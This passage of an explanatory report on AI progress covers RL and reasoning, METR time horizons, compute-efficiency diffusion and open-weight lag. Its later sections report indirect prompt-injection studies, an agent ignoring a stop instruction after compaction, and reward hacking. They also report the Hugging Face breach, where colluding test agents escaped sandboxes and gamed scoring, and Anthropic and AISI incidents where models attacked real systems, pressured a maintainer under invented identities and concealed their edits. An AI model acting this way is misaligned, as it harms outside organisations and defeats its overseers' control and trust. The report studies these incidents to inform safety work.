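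In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to models for mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one experiment, they trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems, then tested it on those problems and 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
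|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training makes the model much better when it gets one attempt at a problem and slightly worse when it gets 256. The trained model favors approaches that often earned a reward, so it no longer solves some problems that need an unusual approach. After step 150, the one-attempt score rose 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new problems. By the end, the model had seen each training problem almost 30 times, so part of the later gain probably comes from remembering those problems.

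Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms. All of them raised pass@1 on the training problems to between 24% and 31%, but pass@256 stayed within about two points of the base model's, slightly below it for five algorithms and slightly above it for Reinforce++. On a competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's solutions to 25 easier word problems that it rarely got right. For 24 of them, at least one solution had sound reasoning, which suggests that lucky guesses don't explain the base model's success.

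Training a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one did raise the whole curve. The smaller model then solved problems that its base model missed even with many attempts. This suggests that the base model's limits are not fixed, but that new ways of solving problems had to come from outside the model.

### Replies from longer and harder training

One objection is that Yue and colleagues tested models with too little training. ProRL trained a small, 1.5-billion-weight model for about 2,000 steps, or 16,000 GPU-hours, on a mix of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues' summary, it found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. The mix of tasks may matter as much as the length of training, since a base model has probably seen far more school mathematics than logic puzzles.

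Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in the same trained model. They trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave it up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. On most mathematics tests, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as in the earlier study. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. This took only 200 training steps, so training can broaden what a model can solve even when it is short.

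The same team also sorted the models' solutions by their main idea. The trained model used an average of 2.66 approaches per question, compared with the base model's 3.24. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to that question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's used a faster binary search.

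Sixteen responses are too few to show that an approach is new. If the base model used binary search 2% of the time, there would still be a 72% chance that none of 16 responses used it. The same problem affects pass@1024. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, pass@1024 rises from about 10% to almost 100%, even though the base model could already solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues prove in a simplified model that reinforcement learning can broaden results in this way without adding any new strategies.

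Other results from 2026 mostly support the view that reinforcement learning selects among abilities a model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the benefit from short training came from more reliable formatting, but longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

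*Select and Improve* (2026) controlled which strategies its models knew before reinforcement learning. One model was fine-tuned on examples that reason forward from the given facts, another on examples that reason backward from the goal, and a third on a mixture of both. Reinforcement learning helped the single-strategy models with longer problems, but their accuracy levelled off at about 60% and 50%. The third model did better because it could learn which strategy suited which problem. Its advantage came from the fine-tuning examples, but it needed reinforcement learning to use them well.

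Developers can also combine the two deliberately. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of what the base model can solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Because the teacher supplied new reasoning, the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone would have found it.

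There is fairly good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics mainly makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find. The evidence that this also holds for agents is much weaker. Yue and colleagues tested single answers, and they name repeated interaction with an environment as one way that training might go beyond the base model. A tool's result can also give the model information that was in neither its weights nor the prompt.

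The distinction also matters less in practice for long tasks. If training raises a model's success rate on each step from 70% to 95%, its chance of completing 60 steps without a mistake rises from about one in two billion to one in 22. Even if the base model already had the ability, nobody could have used it. Many actions, such as buying a train ticket, also can't be repeated until one attempt works.

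### Time horizons as a measure of autonomous work

METR's time horizons measure agents directly on tasks that require many actions. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person, in many cases by timing people who do it. It then runs an agent on the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form,

chance of success = σ(β · log<sub>2</sub>(h / t))

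where σ is again the logistic function, h is the 50% time horizon, t is the time a person needs, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With an h of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, the agent would complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes, so a time horizon of an hour does not mean that someone can rely on the agent for an hour's work.

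| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR published the figures for the first four models in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March it corrected its method, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%. The January data imply that the time horizon has doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019.

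The last row has only a lower limit because METR's longest tasks are now too short. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the agent fails about half the time. If an agent completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a few failures and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A later model could be much better at long projects without getting a meaningfully higher figure.

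Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the growth of time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, about when reasoning models appeared. Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index also sped up, from about 8 points a year to about 15. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning made a large difference. But the index's speedup began in April 2024, about five months before OpenAI released a first version of o1, so reasoning models can't have caused all of it unless the estimated date is wrong.

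Even a perfectly timed change would not show how much of the time horizon comes from post-training. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic could have changed the base model, its training data, the context window and the reinforcement learning, and METR could have given the agents better scaffolds. Several of these changes may be needed together. For example, a model trained to use tools well still can't finish a 12-hour task if it loses the record of what it tried in the first hour.

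An experiment could separate some of these causes by running the same base model in the same scaffold with and without training on agent tasks. Changing only the scaffold can have a large effect, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but scores on that benchmark can't be converted into hours of work.

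## How efficiency gains change who can build a model, and how fast

When an advance lowers the compute needed for a given level of performance, more people can afford to train a model that good. Developers who could already afford it can spend the same money on a better one. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use a simple framework of these two effects to work out who gets a dangerous capability first and how it spreads.

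### The access effect and the performance effect

The framework treats performance p, such as accuracy on a test, as a function of the money i that a developer spends on training compute:

p = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i))

As chips get cheaper, the same money buys more FLOP, and better algorithms get more performance from those FLOP. Together, these improvements lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance (the access effect) and raise the performance a given budget can buy (the performance effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 but about $5 in 2021.

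Suppose a training run costs $100 million today and chip prices stay the same. The future cost of training an equally capable model depends heavily on the yearly rate of efficiency gains, and estimates of that rate differ widely.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Cost of the same performance after 2 years | After 4 years | Cost today of what $100 million will buy in 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $25 million | $6.3 million | $1.6 billion |
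| 3-fold | $11 million | $1.2 million | $8.1 billion |
| 10-fold | $1 million | $10,000 | $1 trillion |

Chips also get cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that computation per dollar doubles about every two years, which would reduce the $1.2 million to about $0.3 million.

A developer that keeps spending $100 million stays ahead, because by the time others can afford to train a model as good as its old one, it has a much better model. The largest developers have also raised their budgets. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in compute in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

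Epoch AI points out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving. Better methods make a large training run more worthwhile, as long as a better model is worth more money. Cheaper training could in principle lead developers to spend less instead, as some commentators predicted after DeepSeek-V3 matched the largest Llama 3 model with about a tenth of the compute.

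### The time available for defence

Suppose a dangerous capability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, appears once a model reaches the performance that $100 million buys today. At a 3-fold yearly gain, a developer with a smaller fixed budget reaches it after

log(100 million / budget) / log(3) years

A company with $10 million has to wait about 2.1 years, a research group with $1 million 4.2 years, and an individual with $10,000 8.4 years. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first at the largest developers and spread later. In the interval, which they call the critical period, the developer can test the model and warn governments, which can restrict other things an attacker needs, such as synthetic DNA. The developer can also use its models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

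Efficiency gains also limit what a pause can achieve. If the largest developers all stopped short of a dangerous capability, these gains would still gradually bring it within reach of others.

Some dangerous capabilities may need little compute even without efficiency gains. The protein-structure program AlphaFold took about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. A specialised biological tool could therefore first appear in a small laboratory.

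Four conditions change how long the interval lasts or how useful it is:

- **Performance ceilings.** Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which extra compute hardly helped and smaller developers could catch up. Near such a ceiling, a large developer can't rely on having a better model for defence, though it can still run many more copies.
- **Secret methods.** OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 but almost nothing about GPT-4. If outsiders' methods improve only 2-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the company with $10 million waits 3.3 years instead of 2.1.
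- **Released weights.** Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, so the interval ends at once.
- **Tasks where attack is easier than defence.** Even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

Keeping a method secret may delay competitors by only months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and that several companies followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months.

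Once a model's weights are released, users have to pay only to run it, not to train it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, used public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users to create working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Here the attacker needs only one working exploit, while the defender has to update every user's browser.

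Released weights help defenders too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A critic in the article replies that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

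The delay between the best closed models and comparable open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, gives a rough measure of this interval. Epoch AI put the average delay on its capability index at three months in October 2025 and at four months, or 8 index points, in May 2026. At the index's recent growth of about 15 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about six months, so the estimate depends partly on how one measures the delay.

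*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. One network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks and a nearly seven-month-old one on the networks. The network results are weaker evidence because there are few networks and they have no active defenders.

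| Date of measurement | Area | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | general capability | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | general capability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| most of 2025 | cyberattacks | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| July 2026 | cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

These figures don't show the gap narrowing steadily, and they measure only the age of the closed model that an open model has matched. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in cyber capability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

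Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, illustrates the difference between general and cyber capability. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Amodei put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Kimi K3 rivalled leading American models on important benchmarks, but those benchmarks did not test cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, puts the model's cyber capabilities significantly below those of the newest closed models.

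Even so, a capability can spread quickly once it appears. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on a test of long cyberattacks at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later. Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to reliability over long operations than to knowledge of cybersecurity.

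The measured general delay of three or four months is shorter than the framework would have predicted. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI. If everyone has the same methods, efficiency improves 3-fold a year, and all developers increase their compute 4.5-fold a year, then effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be about 11 months behind. If efficiency instead improves 10-fold a year, it would be about 7 months behind.

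Individual models show the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though Epoch's figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on the index. Algorithms that everyone shares can hardly explain how it came so close with so much less compute.

Benchmark scores may overstate how useful the followers' models are. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement about it in January 2025. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue, so open models may be catching up in real use as well.

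### When the gains appear mainly at large scale

Gains from better algorithms depend on scale, which should make the followers' position worse. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, algorithms may have improved efficiency only 20-fold in about a decade, or roughly 1.3-fold a year, which is less than the 32-fold gain from cheaper hardware. At 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their trend value for notable models in 2023, they estimate a 3,360-fold improvement. They conclude that developers with large compute budgets have benefited far more from new algorithms than those with small budgets.

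The invented curves used earlier, which gain 15 and 24 points per tenfold increase in compute, show what this does to the two effects.

| Training compute | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 20% | 20% |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 35% | 44% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 50% | 68% |

The smallest developer gains nothing, while the largest developer's lead over one with a tenth of its compute grows from 15 points to 24. The largest developer's compute-equivalent gain is 16, but the compute needed for its old score of 50% falls only 5.6-fold, to 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A yearly rate measured on the largest models can therefore overstate how much less compute others need each year to match those models' existing capabilities.

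Better data may partly offset this, since careful filtering seems to help small models more than large ones. But if scale dependence is as strong as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the short delay of open-weight models is even harder to explain.

### Learning from a larger model's output

Distillation is probably part of the explanation. The framework assumes that developers pay for their own progress, but a developer that trains on a larger model's answers benefits from someone else's spending without needing that model's weights. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes only around 4 billion tokens of text. The table shows how well Qwen models of different sizes did after this training.

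| Model | Weights used per token | Mathematics (MATH) | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smaller models keep most of the larger models' performance on the mathematics test but lose much of it on the science test. They save several-fold in pre-training compute on the science test, and many times more than that on the mathematics test. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI analysis, guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it.

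A 3-fold compute saving would cut the predicted delay from 11 months to about 5.5, or from 7 months to about 4. This fits the measured delay better, but copied methods or tests that overstate open models' abilities could also explain why the measured delay is shorter than predicted.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's output, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of it. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's poor cyber results support a similar accusation by the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Those results are weak evidence, because a model can be bad at cyberattacks for many other reasons.

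Epoch AI points out that distillation mostly helps more developers reach existing capabilities, whereas a method such as DeepSeek's latent attention can also improve the largest models. Distillation requires access to the larger model, so a leading developer can slow it by offering its best models only to selected customers. To act reliably in many environments, a model probably also still needs reinforcement learning on its own attempts, which training on a larger model's answers can't fully replace.

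### Whether software gains could speed themselves up

Efficiency gains could also speed up AI progress. If AI systems could do all AI research, better software would let a developer run more or smarter AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would improve the software further. Some forecasters expect this feedback to produce a "software intelligence explosion", in which progress accelerates without more hardware.

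In the framework described in Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI, whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research, r. Each doubling of total research multiplies efficiency by 2<sup>r</sup>. The next doubling takes twice as much research, but if research speed rises in proportion to efficiency, the AI systems doing the research work 2<sup>r</sup> times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2<sup>r</sup> times as long as the one before.

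| Returns r | Efficiency gain per doubling of research | Months for successive doublings, if the first takes 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 12, 17, 24 |
| 1 | 2-fold | 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | 4-fold | 12, 6, 3 |

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Published estimates lie on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain. Many assume that efficiency improved 3-fold a year. Ho now thinks 10-fold is closer and expects the correction to raise r several-fold. By the definition above, it would roughly double r, since log 10 is about 2.1 times log 3, if the estimate of past research effort stays the same. Either increase would make an explosion look more likely.

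Those who see compute as the bottleneck reply that these estimates count gains from larger training runs as the work of researchers. If most of the measured progress came from using the transformer and the Chinchilla correction at ever larger scales, a million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could not repeat it. Researchers also need compute for experiments. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, says many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out the opposite risk, that researchers overlook a method whose advantage appears only at large scale. Ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips could not run ten times as many large experiments.

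AI researchers might get around the bottleneck by finding methods that work much better at existing scales, or by building better data and training environments. Ho doubts this is easy, since people would presumably have found such methods already, but he doesn't rule it out for systems much more capable than people. The reply is also weaker if recent progress came mainly from data, because better data may not need larger training runs.

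Ho concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he thought before the review, though compute bottlenecks don't rule it out. He gives about a 15% chance to an extreme version, in which efficiency improves 100,000-fold in one year, a gain that would take five years at his estimate of the current rate.

A much smaller speed-up could still change who leads. Developers with the most chips can run the most copies of the best models to help with their own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the benefit of this as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected it to grow within a few years. That growth could widen the gap in capabilities between developers even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

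## How longer context and autonomous action change the risks

Making a model cheaper to run lets more people use it and lets its owner run more copies, but it does not add to what each copy can do. If the model only reads a few pages and writes an answer, a person still has to choose the pages, read the answer and act on it. A longer context window lets the model read far more text than anyone will check beforehand, and tools let it act on that text before anyone has seen its answer.

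Low cost also matters more once models can act. Ten thousand agents can send emails, change files and spend money, while chatbots only produce answers that people may or may not use.

### Misleading instructions in outside text

A transformer receives the user's request, a web page and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens. Training teaches it to prioritize the user's instructions, but nothing in the attention mechanism enforces this. Anyone who can put text where an agent will read it, such as in a product review or a code comment, can therefore try to give the agent instructions. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

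A longer context window can increase an agent's exposure to such instructions. If one document in 10,000 contains them, an agent that reads 10 documents has a 0.1% chance of encountering them, while one that reads 1,000 has a chance of about 9.5%. A million-token window holds about 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each.

A long context also gathers private material in one place. A user might load months of email, a set of contracts and a file containing passwords, whereas a search would have retrieved only a few passages. If the agent can also send messages, one misleading passage may be enough to make it leak any of this material.

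The potential harm depends on the agent's tools. A model that only writes text can give a misleading answer, which the user may notice. A browser agent, as Anthropic points out, can open pages, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and an attacker who influences the agent can use all of these abilities.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on how often such attacks work. It describes a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 invented situations. In each situation, the participant controlled one piece of outside text and had to make the agent do something harmful. In nearly all of them, the agent's final reply also had to hide what had happened. For example, a user asks an agent to look for urgent emails. Text in a marketing email leads the agent to mark a message about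 a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so the user misses the deadline.

Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all. Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for a single exchange, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually have to guess both, but they can try many times. At a 0.5% success rate, 100 independent attempts have a 39% chance of at least one success.

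Those models date from 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan, which ran the competition, had repeated it several times by August 2026, covering harms that include stealing private data, destroying data and making unintended payments. Newer models do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

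In Anthropic's own browser software, no attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 test scenarios. That is a strong result, but attacks could still succeed in a little over 2% of such scenarios, and attackers will look for situations that the test left out. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

### Instructions that disappear from a summary

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent ran in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, on a computer in her home. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. In a post that Willison quotes, Yue explains that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the resulting summary left out her instruction to wait.

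The agent began deleting emails. Yue sent three messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, whereas AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The explanation is Yue's own, but later experiments show that it is plausible.

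In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set up a similar inbox and ran 100 sessions with an open-weight model. The agent never deleted an email without permission before the scaffold summarised the context. After the summary, it did so in 30 sessions, when the user had written only something like "continue".

| Summary | Sessions | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|---|
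| kept the instruction | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| lost the instruction | 75 | 28 (37%) |

Repeating the instruction right after the summary reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the missing instruction explains much of the problem but not all. The rest of the summary may also contribute. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, when the user had asked only for suggestions.

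In broader tests of several summarising methods, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. In one set of tests, they kept about 90% when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but the share fell as the history grew to 100,000 tokens. A short trial like Yue's test inbox can therefore work perfectly without showing whether instructions will be kept during a longer, real task.

Most of the models that wrote these summaries were small. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on long programming tasks. One task was to rebuild an existing program without copying the original, building on its code or using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules, and the tenth left out about two.

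Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 of the three rules, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. But when agents cheated on this task, they started before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why they began cheating.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real programming sessions. The next summary after each instruction kept it 81% of the time. The summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suspect that a model's summary includes what is needed to continue the task, and that it omits prohibitions because the model can continue without them, though not properly. For two of the models, test scores hardly changed with the number of summaries, so a developer who watched only the scores would not notice that the rules were missing.

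A longer context window reduces this risk on any given task, because the scaffold summarises less often. When Salle and colleagues raised the context limit from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, the GPT models produced 2 or fewer summaries per run, down from 15 to 28. The risk returns when people use the longer window for longer tasks.

Models can also become less likely to follow instructions that are still in the context. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites a study in which models followed prohibitions less reliably as a conversation grew longer. Researchers have found that very long prompts can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

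Wang and colleagues stored the user's standing instructions separately and added them to every summary. More than 90% of the instructions then survived, without any change to the model.

### Errors and harmful aims without a person at each step

When a chatbot suggests a wrong command, it does no damage until someone runs it, but an agent runs the command itself and builds its next step on the result. Small error rates therefore add up over a long task. The table shows the chance of completing a task if steps fail independently and any failure ruins the task.

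| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer whom Goldman interviewed, had the first figure in mind when he called a system with 95% accuracy per step chaotic over 20 steps. These figures are too pessimistic for agents that can check their work. If an agent with 99% reliability per step notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors, it does as well as one with 99.9% reliability and completes 100 steps 90% of the time. This works for a faulty edit to a program, which a test can reveal and a second edit can undo, but not for a payment or an email that has already gone out.

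Autonomous action also reduces the work that a person with a harmful aim has to do. If a model only gives advice, the person must still act on it, which limits how many people they can target. An agent can research the targets, write to them and respond to their replies, so the limit becomes the cost of running the agent.

Running many copies of one agent can add a further problem, because they share the same weights. When an email provider changes what a button does, for example, a thousand copies may all make the same mistake on the same day, while a thousand human assistants would make different ones.

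Reinforcement learning can teach a model reward hacking, which also becomes more dangerous once the model can act. A text model that reward hacks usually produces a bad answer that scores well. An agent has more ways to raise its score, including tampering with the system that runs the test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Agents in these tests broke out of their isolated environments, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had directed them to. OpenAI described the events in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

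OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared system, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack. According to METR, the agents reached some results that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others.

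Many of the agents' tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents quickly worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks, but they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers.

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions online. Either way, the attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found its answer.

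Training probably contributed. OpenAI reviewed a training run used to produce the main model involved and found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their tools and searched for hidden files, and that the training had reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says only that this may have made the later behaviour more likely, which seems fair, since nobody has trained the same model without that reinforcement for comparison.

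Communication between agents made the attack much larger than a single agent could have managed, and it weakened some agents' restraint. One agent wrote that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Other agents wrote that the attack was unethical and left.

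Long runs also contributed to the incident. The agents that drove it used an unusually large amount of reasoning, and OpenAI observed that some tried riskier approaches the longer they worked. The incident also required tools for running code and reaching a network. A text-only model that had been changed only so that it needed less compute would have given a wrong answer to an impossible task and stopped.

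The inquiry had limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which supplied the data and could remove confidential details from the report. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. In a summary with the same title, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, adds that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Most of the rest came from a model OpenAI used only internally.

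People could also have stopped the attack earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. It later found that the system it uses elsewhere to monitor agents' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests.

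### Incidents in Anthropic's and AISI's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of these runs. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published the report, and neither had noticed the break-in.

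The models' task was to find a piece of data hidden in a simulated network, and the prompt stated that they had no internet access. In fact they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment. When the models came across real systems, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise. They responded differently once there were signs that the systems were real:

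- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised in all four of its runs that the target was a real company, but continued. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** wrote that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. It published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems.
- **An unreleased research model** broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

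The ability to use tools on a live network mattered most. The models used only basic methods, and communication between agents played no part. Mythos 5 also needed a long run because it had to get past a series of obstacles before it could publish anything. Anthropic says the three cases may be a sign that newer models behave better, but warns that they were not a controlled comparison.

AISI's case came closer to deliberate deception. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which AISI ran seven models on a cybersecurity challenge, in 122 total runs. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access to see what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the task that targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

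In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But AISI notes that in several cases the outcome depended on people being alert, with no technical barrier as a backup.

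Live internet access and long runs mattered most here. An agent that had to stop after one refusal could not have come back with a new identity. Communication between agents mattered less than it did at OpenAI, though one agent publicly posted offers to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used.

A faulty test is again part of the explanation. In some runs, the prompt wrongly implied that the challenge had no solution within the rules. But agents also went outside the task in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it as intended.

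| Tests | How agents reached the internet | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | they broke out of isolation | communication between agents, long runs |
| Anthropic | the test left access open by mistake | tools on a live network |
| AISI | the testers allowed it | tools on a live network, long runs |

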